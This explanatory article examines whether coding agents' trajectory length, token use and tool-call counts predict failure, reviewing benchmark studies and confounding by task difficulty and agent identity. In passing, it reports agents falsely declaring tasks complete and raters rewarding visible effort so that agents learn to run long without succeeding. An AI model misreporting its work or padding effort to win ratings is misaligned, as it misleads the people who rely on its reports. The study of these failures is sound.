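# Trajectory length and tool-call counts as predictors of coding-agent failure

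## What an agent's log records and how its length is counted

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools to read files, edit them, and run commands and tests, repeatedly, until it finishes or something stops it. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the scaffold (or "harness" or "framework" in some papers), supplies the instructions, tools and limits, carries out each tool call, and passes the result back to the model. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A trajectory is the ordered log of a run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Length is the easiest property of a trajectory to measure, and both researchers and the people who pay for the runs want to know whether runs with long trajectories are more likely to fail.

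### A bug fix in eight entries

The run below follows an example in *How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. The sequence of tool calls comes from Anthropic's example, but the thoughts and the round token counts are invented. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one, that a model reads or writes as a unit.

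| Entry | Source | Content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer and scaffold | Standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the request to fix the failing tests | 4,000 |
| 2 | Model | Thought: see what fails first. One tool call: run the tests | 100 |
| 3 | Tools | Test output with three failures | 500 |
| 4 | Model | Thought: compare the code with what the tests expect. Two tool calls: read auth.ts, read its test file | 100 |
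| 5 | Tools | The text of both files | 3,000 |
| 6 | Model | Thought: the expiry check mixes seconds and milliseconds. Two tool calls: edit auth.ts, run the tests again | 300 |
| 7 | Tools | Confirmation of the edit, and test output with three passes | 200 |
| 8 | Model | Closing message: bug fixed, all three tests pass. No tool call | 50 |

Entries 2 to 7 are three rounds of the tool loop, with two entries each. The model writes a thought and one or more requests, the scaffold executes the requests and appends the results, and the model runs again on the longer log. Entry 8 contains no request, so the scaffold treats it as the final answer and the run ends.

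The closing message reports success, but benchmarks don't use it to score the run. Much of this research uses *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks collected from real issues (bug reports and feature requests) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Evaluators apply the agent's final code changes and run a test suite that, according to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), stays hidden during the run. The suite contains at least one test that failed before the original developers' fix and passed after it, plus tests of features that already worked. A run counts as resolved if every test passes and as failed otherwise, even if the agent found the right file, understood the bug and got only one line wrong.

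Later benchmarks kept the same pattern, including SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for clear descriptions and reliable tests. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists versions for other programming languages and longer tasks. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, tests the final state of the machine instead of a code change. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Terminal-Bench also gives no credit for intermediate actions.

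### Counting the same run

Researchers and toolmakers would give quite different lengths for the auth.ts run, partly because they use "step" and "turn" to mean different things.

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define a trajectory as a sequence of triples, each with one thought, one action and one result, and its length as the number of triples. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, use the same three categories but count every thought, action and result as a separate step, because they wanted finer detail and did not want to assume that neighbouring events belong together. If a log repeats thought, action and result in order, their method gives three times the length that Bouzenia and Pradel's does. Zhao and colleagues use "step" for one agent turn with one piece of reasoning and one action. Mehtiyev and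 Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, count each action once and give it a symbol that also encodes the response to it, so a clean edit and an edit that causes a syntax error get different symbols.

Anthropic and OpenAI define "turn" differently. For Anthropic, it is one round trip between model and tools. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses the word for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* documents a shared log format that numbers the user's message as step 1 and records each tool result inside the model step that called the tool.

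| Unit | Length of the auth.ts run |
|---|---|
| Turns as Bolin uses the word | 1 |
| Turns as Anthropic uses the word | 4, of which 3 contain tool calls |
| Tool calls | 5 |
| Steps in Harbor's format | 5 |
| Thought-action-result triples (Bouzenia and Pradel) | 3 or 5 |
| Thoughts, actions and results counted singly (Majgaonkar and colleagues) | 13 or 14 |

Some rows are ambiguous because the definitions leave details open. Entries 4 and 6 each have one thought followed by two tool calls, which doesn't fit a triple exactly, so a program that converts the log can treat each entry as one triple or split it in two. The single count is 13 if only the three thoughts before tool calls count as thoughts, and 14 if the closing message does too. Harbor's count of 5 matches the number of tool calls only by coincidence.

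So an average of 30 steps in one paper and 90 in another may describe the same behaviour. Converting the units is not enough, because scaffolds divide the work differently. The scaffold in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) accepts exactly one thought and one command per step, so the five tool calls above would take five rounds instead of three, even though the work is the same. Delegation can hide work altogether. In Anthropic's scaffold, the agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, a second copy of the model with a fresh history, and only the subagent's final answer comes back to the main log. Forty tool calls by the subagent then appear there as the result of a single call.

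Clock time avoids these problems of definition, and anyone can compute it from Harbor's format, which stores a timestamp for each step. But it depends on the speed of the model's servers and of the project's tests as well as on the agent's behaviour. A run with one slow test suite can take longer than a run with thirty quick searches. Some scaffolds also execute several file reads at once, which reduces the clock time without changing the number of tool calls.

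### Why input tokens grow faster than steps

Every thought, command and test result consists of tokens, so a token count can cover a whole run, but counts from different models are not directly comparable. Jimenez and colleagues note that the same text takes 42% more tokens on average in the encoding of Meta's Llama models than in GPT-4's. A larger problem is that "the tokens of a run" can mean two very different totals.

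The scaffold usually resends the whole history to the model at every call: the standing instructions, the request, and every earlier thought, command and result. In the auth.ts run, the first call has 4,000 input tokens. The second has 4,600 because the history now includes entries 2 and 3, the third has 7,700 because it also includes the two files, and the fourth has 8,200. The four calls total 24,500 input tokens, although the finished log holds only 8,250 tokens of text, 550 of which the model wrote. Bouzenia and Pradel use the "cost" of a trajectory to mean the total that counts the repeated input.

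For a longer run, let the first prompt have $S$ tokens and let each round add $a$ more. Over $n$ model calls the input comes to

$$nS + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

With $S = 4{,}000$ and $a = 1{,}000$, ten calls need 85,000 input tokens, twenty need 270,000, forty need 940,000 and eighty need about 3.5 million. Doubling the calls from forty to eighty multiplies the input by 3.7. This growth is quadratic, although Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it exponential in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*. Bolin acknowledges that the data sent by OpenAI's agent Codex also grows quadratically.

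This affects percentages as well as raw counts. If failed runs have 20% more rounds than resolved ones, and each round adds about the same amount of text, they use between 20% and roughly 44% more input tokens, depending on how large the first prompt is relative to the text added later. Two papers could therefore correctly report different percentages for the same runs if one counts rounds and the other counts input tokens.

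Scaffolds and providers can reduce the effect of this growth. A model can take in only so much text per call, a limit called the context window. When a log nears that limit, both Claude Code and Codex replace the older history with a summary, which is called compaction. The input per call then drops and starts to climb again. Yang and colleagues' scaffold instead shortens every tool result older than the last five to a single line throughout the run. Providers can also cache the computation for the part of the prompt that has not changed since the previous call, and charge less for it. According to Bolin, the work of running the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, as long as the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Changing the list of tools mid-run can break that match.

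A run's dollar cost depends on its token counts and the provider's prices. Bai and colleagues report that when they ran their experiments, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million uncached input tokens for GPT-5, $0.125 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, the auth.ts run costs about 3.6 cents with no caching and about 1.8 cents if the provider caches everything it has already received, even though the log is identical. Average cost also depends on which runs are included. Yang and colleagues averaged only over resolved runs, so their figure excludes the cost of failed runs.

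### The step cap

An agent that never writes a closing message would run forever, so scaffolds usually have a step cap, a limit on steps, tokens, cost or time at which they end the run. In the runs that Bouzenia and Pradel studied, RepairAgent had a cap of 40 iterations and OpenHands had a cap of 100. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope allows 250 steps per task by default in its small version of SWE-bench Verified, and separately limits each command to 60 seconds. Yang and colleagues set a budget of 4 dollars per task. Anthropic's toolkit has no limit unless the developer sets one, and its cap on turns does not count the closing message. A cap of two turns would have stopped the auth.ts run just before the edit.

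When a run reached its cost limit, Yang and colleagues' scaffold automatically submitted whatever edits existed, so the run could still pass the hidden tests. Anthropic's toolkit returns an error and no final answer when a run hits its cap. In both cases the cap determines the run's recorded length, so including such runs distorts any comparison between resolved and failed runs.

### Length, effort and ratings

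If longer runs are more likely to fail, raters who reward visible effort may be rewarding failing runs. A person watching an agent work sees it open files, run tests and fill the screen with text, and may take these signs of work, called effort cues, for signs of quality. An automated judge, a language model or other scoring model that grades runs in a person's place, may do the same.

The answer matters more because ratings are used to train agents and rank models. Harbor's log format exists partly so that developers can feed trajectories back into training, either by having a model imitate selected runs (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding it for runs that score well (reinforcement learning). Where hidden tests exist, developers can use them to select and score runs. But most everyday requests, such as tidying up a module or improving an error message, have no hidden tests, so companies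 rely on human judgement. People compare two outputs and pick the better one, the company trains a reward model to predict their choices, and the agent learns to produce what the reward model scores highly. Some public leaderboards also rank models by counting people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers.

Suppose one agent fixes a bug in five tool calls, while another makes sixty, repeatedly rewrites the same function, and fails to fix the bug. A rater who cannot see the hidden tests and takes the long log as a sign of diligence will pick the second. Enough choices like that would train an agent to work at length whether or not it succeeds, and would rank the second agent above the first.

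Raters usually compare runs on the same task, so the harm from preferring runs that show more effort depends on why failed runs are longer. They may be longer only because hard tasks take more work and also defeat agents more often. In that case, the longer of two runs on one bug need not be the worse one, and the preference mostly wastes money. But if the longer run on the same bug does tend to be the failed one, the preference favors failed runs.

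## One agent across many tasks: failed runs are usually longer

The simplest way to test whether run length is correlated with failure is to take all the runs one agent made on a benchmark, split them by outcome and compare their average lengths. Most studies that do this find that failed runs are longer. The gap ranges from a few percent to several times the length of a resolved run, though some agents on two benchmarks from 2026 showed almost no gap.

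### Three agents on SWE-bench

Majgaonkar and colleagues expected failed runs to be longer because a stuck agent keeps trying. They used published trajectories of two open-source agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and produced their own for a third, Prometheus. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Each thought, action or result counts as one step here, so a round has about three steps.

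| Agent and benchmark | Mean steps, resolved | Mean steps, failed | Gap | Standard deviation, resolved | Standard deviation, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158 | 178 | 12.6% | 55 | 58 |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152 | 180 | 18.5% | 56 | 59 |
| OpenHands, Lite | 61 | 80 | 31.0% | 47 | 61 |
| OpenHands, Verified | 54 | 99 | 82.5% | 40 | 81 |
| Prometheus, Lite | 87 | 136 | 56.6% | 35 | 101 |
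| Prometheus, Verified | 147 | 221 | 50.7% | 74 | 134 |

The failed runs are longer in all six rows. Majgaonkar and colleagues report no significance test, but chance is unlikely to explain the gaps, because even the smallest are about three standard errors wide given the numbers of runs they list. Mehtiyev and Assunção later repeated the comparison for 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that failed runs were longer for every agent, by 14.0% to 111.9%.

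These averages are a poor guide to any single run because the two groups overlap heavily. On Lite, SWE-agent's failed runs average 20 steps more than its resolved runs, but the standard deviation within each group is over 50 steps. If lengths were normally distributed, a randomly chosen failed run would be longer than a randomly chosen resolved run about 60% of the time. For OpenHands on Verified, the figure would be about 69%. These are rough estimates because the real distributions have long tails. SWE-agent's longest run on each benchmark was resolved, at 537 steps on Lite and 447 on Verified.

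SWE-agent takes the most steps on Lite and has the smallest percentage gaps between failed and successful runs on both benchmarks. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that working in many small steps makes a mistake less harmful, but the percentages overstate the evidence for this. On Lite, failed runs are longer by 20 steps for SWE-agent and 19 for OpenHands. These become 12.6% and 31.0% because SWE-agent's successful runs take 158 steps and OpenHands's take 61. On Verified, SWE-agent's gap is also smaller in absolute terms (28 steps against 45). However, the SWE-agent runs used Claude 4 Sonnet, while the OpenHands runs date from October 2024 and used an earlier Sonnet model, so the difference could be due to the model instead of the scaffold.

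Prometheus is also hard to compare across the two benchmarks because it ran on GPT-4o for Lite and Devstral Medium for Verified. Its resolved runs grew from 87 to 147 steps, but we can't tell how much of that growth came from the new tasks and how much from the new model. OpenHands and SWE-agent each used one model for both benchmarks.

For OpenHands and Prometheus, the failed runs also vary far more in length than the resolved ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues infer that there are two kinds of failed run, those that end after a fairly ordinary number of steps and those that go on unpredictably. One Prometheus run on a bug in the code checker Pylint shows how an agent can use up its budget without a fix. The agent guessed the cause correctly but hit a recursion limit while trying to reproduce the bug. It then collected more and more context about configuration options and hit another limit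 before writing a patch.

A limit probably affects the OpenHands numbers as well. On both benchmarks, OpenHands's longest successful run and longest failed run each took 295 to 297 steps. A cap of 100 rounds, with three steps per round, would produce maximums like these, and the OpenHands runs that Bouzenia and Pradel studied had such a cap. If a cap stopped these runs, the recorded gap understates how much longer the failed runs would have been without it.

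### Cost, time and tool calls

Other measures of length often give larger gaps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave four commercial coding agents the same 404 bugs (372 in Java and 32 in Python), each needing edits in at least two separate places. The table shows how much more the average failed run cost and how much longer it took.

| Agent | Failed runs | Cost, failed / resolved | Mean time, resolved | Mean time, failed |
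|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 295 | 1.26 | 335 s | 451 s |
| Codex | 51 | 1.74 | 310 s | 1,332 s |
| Claude Code | 29 | 1.96 | 346 s | 642 s |
| Gemini CLI | 230 | 5.42 | 152 s | 472 s |

All four agents used more resources on failed runs than on successful ones, although the Claude Code figure is based on only 29 failed runs. The largest ratio was higher than in earlier work that *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes, where failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones.

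The gap between failed and successful runs depends heavily on the measure. Codex's failures cost 1.74 times as much as its successes but took 4.3 times as long. Claude Code's failed runs look shorter than its resolved runs if only new input tokens are counted, because they used 69% fewer, but they read 110% more tokens from the cache and wrote 55% more output. The Codex token counts are uncertain because Codex did not log its tokens, and Nashid and colleagues reconstructed them from the text of prompts and replies. Their total for a resolved bug is less than a tenth of Gemini CLI's, so the reconstruction may leave out the history that the scaffold resends at every call. If so, the true cost ratio for Codex is probably higher.

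The set-up may also have made failed runs longer. The prompt gave the agents commands for running the failing tests and defined success as zero test failures, so an agent could often see that it had not finished. SWE-bench hides its tests, so an agent with a wrong fix may see no sign of trouble and stop early.

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, held the model fixed and changed the scaffold. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per task, with a limit of 600 seconds per run. About 30% of the 3,500 runs succeeded. Resolved runs averaged 7.2 tool calls and 258,700 tokens, while failed runs averaged 12.95 tool calls and 697,700 tokens. Failed runs made 1.8 times as many calls but used 2.7 times as many tokens, as expected when input tokens grow faster than calls.

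The 3,500 runs cover only 50 tasks, each repeated 70 times, so they are weaker evidence than 3,500 runs on different tasks would be. When the same release tried the same task twice, the two runs had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. Comparing failed runs with resolved ones is therefore largely comparing tasks this model can't do with tasks it can. Ben Sghaier and colleagues corrected for differences between tasks when they compared the token use of different releases, by measuring each run against the average for its task, but not when they compared failed runs with resolved ones. They suggest that failing runs get trapped in cycles of editing, testing and reading, but offer this only as a plausible explanation.

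However, when they compared releases on the same 50 tasks, the releases that used more tokens were neither better nor worse at resolving them (a rank correlation of about −0.02).

### Two benchmarks with little or no gap

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested seven agents on 199 tasks in one codebase, a compiler for numerical computing. Nearly all the tasks require adding a new feature. A run succeeds if the finished code passes both the project's existing tests and the tests the agent wrote for its feature.

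Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 was the strongest agent, passing 64.8% of the tasks, and its failed runs were no longer on average than its successful ones. It averaged 69 tool calls on both, and 108 steps on failures against 109 on successes. The other six agents all made more calls when they failed. The increase was smallest for an agent running Qwen3-Coder, which averaged 123 calls on successes and 5 more on failures, and largest for one running Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from 66 to 115.

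In 68.6% of the failed runs with Opus 4.7, the code passed at least 90% of the agent's own tests, so many of these failures look like near misses. One task asked for a version of dropout, a technique that randomly zeroes values while a neural network trains. The agent wrote about 600 lines, including 53 new tests. All 187 existing tests and 52 of the new ones passed, but the run failed because the code mishandled one number format. The task descriptions told agents not to run the test suite, so an agent that complied would not have seen the failing test and would have had no reason to keep working. But all seven agents got this instruction, and six of them still made more calls in failed runs than in successful ones, so the instruction alone can't explain the result for Opus 4.7.

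Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, found a weak link between run length and score for every model they tested. They ran seven recent models five times each on 100 tasks written by practising engineers, and graded each run from 0 to 1 with partial credit. Within each model, the correlation between steps and score lay between −0.15 and +0.17, so a straight line through the data accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. For at least one model, longer runs tended to score slightly higher.

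Run length varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps (model turns) and scored 63.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5 took 160 and scored 67.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also took 160 steps but scored only 32.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took the most, at 166, and scored 40.0%. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install and run research software, also found that the models with the longest runs were not the most successful. In its failed runs, however, agents spent more of their time on repeated attempts to install and build, so runs of similar length can involve a different mix of work.

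### Newer models, graded scores or harder tasks

ExpertCrowd-SWE uses newer models than the SWE-bench studies and graded rather than pass/fail scores, and Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for current models. Any of these differences could weaken the link between run length and failure.

Some evidence suggests that newer models have a smaller gap. In TensorBench, failed Codex runs used 30 more tool calls than successful ones with GPT-5.3, 23 more with GPT-5.4 and 20 more with GPT-5.5. For Claude Code, the gap was 14 calls with Opus 4.6 and zero with Opus 4.7. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) also reports that pass rates fall as agents edit more files, steeply for older models and more mildly for newer ones. But the weakest agent in TensorBench, which ran Qwen3-Coder, had the second-smallest gap, and GPT-5.5 still had a clear gap despite having the second-highest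 pass rate.

The best evidence against a general trend comes from outside coding. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested models on robot planning tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's failed episodes used an average of 591,162 tokens, 5.1 times the average of 116,435 for its successful ones. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same model's step counts and scores were almost unrelated. So the gap can vary widely between settings, even for a single new model.

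Graded scores could hide a gap that a pass/fail label would show. Suppose a long run finishes 90% of a feature and another run stops after 10%. Both would count as failures on SWE-bench, but the long run would score much higher in ExpertCrowd-SWE. If extra steps often earn partial credit without completing the task, failures could be longer than full successes even though steps and scores are uncorrelated. Vrdoljak and colleagues report the correlation only for the graded score, so this remains possible for their data. Graded scoring doesn't explain the result in TensorBench, which uses pass/fail grading and still found no gap for Opus 4.7.

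Hard tasks don't seem to be a sufficient explanation either. The model that Ben Sghaier and colleagues used resolved only about 30% of its tasks, and the Gemini agent in TensorBench passed 31.7%, yet both had large gaps in length between failed and successful runs. The tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE also varied a lot in difficulty, with average scores per task from 2.5% to 69.5%. Equally hard tasks might have removed one source of the link, because there would be no easy tasks with short successful runs. Task size may matter more. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, and an agent that stops early on such a task probably hasn't done enough to score well. That would put short runs at a disadvantage that is mostly absent when the fix is a few lines.

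Studies also differ in how they treat very long runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran any run that hit the 1,000-step limit or the output token limit. This removed 55 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash, 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 2 by Grok 4.6. If most of these runs would have scored badly, excluding them weakened the correlation for those models. But the other four models had no such exclusions, and their correlations were just as weak.

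A more promising explanation is how failed runs end. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional engineering software, 35.9% of failures with a command-line interface hit the turn limit, and 60.6% ended because the agent declared the task complete. With a graphical interface, 55.3% of failures hit the limit. Runs that hit the limit are necessarily among the longest, but those that end because the agent wrongly declares the task complete may be no longer than successful ones.

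The mix of these endings can change the gap a lot. Suppose resolved runs average 30 steps, unnoticed failures also average 30, and the cap is 100. If 36% of failures hit the cap, the average failed run has 55 steps, 84% more than a resolved one. If only 3% hit it, the average is 32 steps, a gap of 7%. Both shares are realistic. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that 97% of 3,212 unsolved runs by a small coding model ended with the agent declaring its work finished, so unnoticed failures are not limited to strong models. In the robot study, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra's failed runs averaged close to the 640,000-token limit set for some of the tasks, which suggests that many of them used nearly the whole budget.

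This would fit both the long failed runs of agents that could see failing tests and the near misses in TensorBench. It is still a guess for ExpertCrowd-SWE, because Vrdoljak and colleagues do not break down low-scoring runs by how they ended.

### Hard tasks make runs longer and more likely to fail

All of these within-agent comparisons mix easy and hard tasks, and that alone can produce a large gap. Suppose an agent tries 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It always takes 20 steps on an easy task and resolves 80% of them, and always takes 60 steps on a hard task and resolves 20%. Its resolved runs then average

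$$\frac{80 \times 20 + 20 \times 60}{100} = 28$$

steps, and its failed runs average

$$\frac{20 \times 20 + 80 \times 60}{100} = 52.$$

The failed runs are 86% longer than the successful ones, a slightly larger gap than OpenHands had on SWE-bench Verified. But within each task in this example, length is unrelated to the outcome. Stopping the agent at 40 steps would save money on the failures but also lose every success on the hard tasks.

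Real agents behave somewhat like this. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that all 19 of their agents took more steps on harder tasks, meaning those that fewer agents resolve. Nashid and colleagues measure difficulty from the developers' own fix, independently of the agents' results. Their measure is higher when the separate edits in the fix differ more from one another and lie in different files. Depending on the agent, the median was between 0.31 and 0.40 for the bugs it repaired, and between 0.45 and 0.47 for those it failed to repair. So the failed runs in their study used more resources and were also, on average, attempts at more complicated bugs.

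TensorBench allows another rough check. Yan and Kjolstad sorted its tasks into quarters by description length, and the longest descriptions usually ask for changes to more parts of the compiler. If difficulty drives the gap, agents that do much worse on these tasks should also have the largest increase in tool calls when they fail.

| Agent's model | Pass rate, third quarter | Pass rate, longest quarter | Extra tool calls on failure |
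|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 48% | 12% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 16% | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 38% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 14% | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 42% | 14 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 26% | 24% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 74% | 0 |

The table roughly fits this. The four agents whose pass rates fell by 26 points or more also had the largest increases in tool calls. Opus 4.7, which did better on the longest descriptions, had no increase. Seven agents are too few to settle this, and description length is only a crude measure of the work involved. Still, the pattern could explain why Opus 4.7 is an exception, since its failures were not concentrated on the biggest tasks.

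Task difficulty may not account for the whole gap. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) used a single software task, and the median failed run still consumed 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. But those runs came from seven scaffolds and five models, so a wasteful scaffold or a weak model could have caused both the extra tokens and the failures.

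## Different agents on the same task: the link reverses

Researchers can control for task difficulty by comparing different agents on the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção did this with 19 agents and found that those that failed a given task took slightly fewer steps on average than those that succeeded, the opposite of the usual pattern. Yet when they grouped the same runs by agent, failed runs were longer for all 19. Both results can be correct, and neither shows whether working longer helps.

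### Nineteen agents on the same 500 tasks

Mehtiyev and Assunção downloaded 9,374 trajectories that developers had submitted to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The trajectories come from 19 agents, which combine 8 scaffolds with 14 models. The share of tasks resolved ranges from 15.1% for SWE-agent running Claude 3 Opus to 79.2% for the Sonar scaffold running Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent tried each of the 500 tasks once, but timeouts or infrastructure failures left three agents with only 443 to 499 runs.

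Of the tasks, 29 were resolved by every agent and 55 by none. The other 416 are contested tasks, which some agents resolved and others failed. Only contested tasks allow a comparison between resolved and failed runs on the same task.

The size of the correct fix is a poor measure of difficulty, so comparing runs across tasks and adjusting for fix size, though simpler, would not control well for difficulty. The correlation between fix size and the share of agents that resolve a task is only −0.38. Of the 55 tasks that no agent resolved, 12 needed changes to 2 to 8 lines in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each of these 12 would take under an hour.

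In one of these tasks, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens. A bug saves the doubled value with the figure, so each save and reload doubles the resolution again. The correct fix is three lines in the saving code. The best agent spent 61 steps, found the right file and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of the 12 failures to misjudgements like this about where or how broadly to fix the problem. Adjusting for the size of the fix would have counted all 12 tasks as easy.

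### The same runs give opposite answers

To compare failed and resolved runs within each agent, Mehtiyev and Assunção used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in another. They measured the size of the difference with Cliff's delta. Across all pairs of one failed and one resolved run, delta is the share of pairs in which the failed run is longer minus the share in which it is shorter. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to be longer, and 1 means that every failed run is longer than every resolved one.

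The gap was significant for every agent (p < 0.001). The median gap in mean length was 30.5%, and delta ranged from 0.17 to 0.57. Stronger agents tended to have smaller gaps. The median gap was about 24% for the ten agents that resolved more than 65% of the tasks, and 54% for the other nine.

A larger gap in means can come with a smaller delta. Failed runs by the CodeSweep scaffold with the model Kimi K2 were 89.2% longer on average than successful ones, but delta was only 0.38. For SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus, the gap was 20.4% and delta was 0.51. A minority of extremely long failures probably raised CodeSweep's average, while most of the Claude 3 Opus failures were modestly longer.

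For each task, the paper compares the mean length of the runs that resolved it with the mean length of the runs that failed. It tests the 416 differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. Resolved runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, so resolved runs were 11% longer. (The paper says 10%, which is how much shorter the failed runs were.) Resolved runs had the higher average on 263 of the 416 tasks, or 63%, and the test gave p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹.

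The difference is small, and its very small p-value is easy to overinterpret because the same 19 agents appear in all 416 comparisons. If a few strong agents habitually take many steps, they will produce the same gap on task after task. The test is therefore good evidence that these agents would show a similar result on more tasks of this kind, but much weaker evidence that 19 other agents would.

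### How both results can hold when length has no effect

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two agents each try 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Agent S is thorough and fairly capable, while agent W is quick but less capable.

| Agent | Steps on each easy task | Easy tasks resolved | Steps on each hard task | Hard tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 40 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| W | 20 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

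Agent S takes 40 steps on every easy task whether it succeeds or fails, and the other step counts are fixed in the same way. Length therefore has no effect on the outcome. But grouping the runs gives these averages:

| Runs compared | Mean steps, resolved | Mean steps, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent S, all tasks | 47.1 | 56.7 |
| Agent W, all tasks | 23.3 | 32.9 |
| Easy tasks, both agents | 32.9 | 23.3 |
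| Hard tasks, both agents | 56.7 | 47.1 |

As in the earlier example with a single agent, each agent's failed runs are longer because a larger share of them come from hard tasks. But within each kind of task, failed runs are shorter because a larger share of them come from W, whose runs are shorter. On easy tasks, W produces 50 of the 60 failures, while S produces 90 of the 140 successes.

A task-by-task comparison like Mehtiyev and Assunção's would show the reversal even more clearly. If the two agents succeed and fail independently of each other, exactly one of them resolves the task in about 100 of the 200 cases, and in about 90 of those it is S. The successful run is then 20 steps longer than the failed one in about 90% of these cases. That difference would easily pass a significance test, even though making W take another 20 steps would not help it resolve any more tasks.

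This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both of the things being compared and creates a link between them. The third factor is task difficulty when comparing one agent's runs across tasks, and the agent's identity when comparing different agents on the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção also conclude that trajectory length reflects both task difficulty and agent capability, and they advise against using it alone to detect failures.

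One partial remedy is to adjust each run's length for both the agent's usual length and the task's usual length. In the invented example, this would leave no differences in length, because S always takes 20 more steps than W and hard tasks always take 20 more than easy ones. With real agents, though, a task may be unusually hard for one agent, which would then both work longer than usual and fail. Some confounding by difficulty would therefore remain after the adjustment.

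*Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) shows how much such an adjustment can change a result, although it concerns the length of agents' written conclusions about code, not the length of their runs. Across 383 conclusions, length had a correlation of 0.533 with an automated score for relevance to the task, so length alone would account for about 28% of the variation in scores. After controls for the model, experimental condition, task type and codebase, length explained only another 1.6%. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote much longer conclusions than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

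### Do stronger agents work longer?

If agent identity explains the reversal, the stronger agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data should generally take more steps than the weaker ones on the same tasks. Earlier figures suggest that at least some of them do. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' SWE-bench Verified data, even the successful runs of SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet were longer on average than the failed runs of OpenHands with an older Sonnet model. What appear to be the same two agents are in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, where SWE-agent resolved 66.6% of the tasks and OpenHands 53.0%. So when SWE-agent resolves a task that OpenHands fails, the resolved run will usually be longer, whether or not the extra steps helped.

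In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on the same 500 tasks. Two models each ran in two scaffolds.

| Scaffold and model | Median steps | Median tool calls | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 24 | 41 | 78.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 25 | 77.4% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 33 | 33 | 71.6% |
| OpenCode, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 | 16.5 | 71.4% |
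| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 14 | 22 | 64.2% |

For both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, the scaffold with longer runs resolved more tasks. Within each of the five agents, however, failed runs tended to be longer than resolved ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same combination.

Shu and colleagues also grouped tasks by how long human annotators expected them to take, a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how agents perform. The agents failed 15% of the time on tasks expected to take under 15 minutes, 31% on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, and 60% on longer ones. Their runs also got longer as the expected time increased. This supports the explanation that task difficulty causes the pattern within agents.

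But stronger agents don't always have longer runs. In the OpenCode scaffold, GLM-5 took about twice as many steps as Opus 4.6 and resolved almost exactly the same number of tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared models in one lightweight scaffold on the same 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 averaged 20 model calls per task and resolved 359 tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 47 and resolved 317. If only these two agents were compared on their contested tasks, the failed run would probably be the longer one most of the time, as in the usual pattern.

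*SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark for maintaining codebases over time, found the same pattern across 20 models, each limited to 20 turns per task. Weaker models tended to use all their turns without meeting every requirement, while stronger models finished early.

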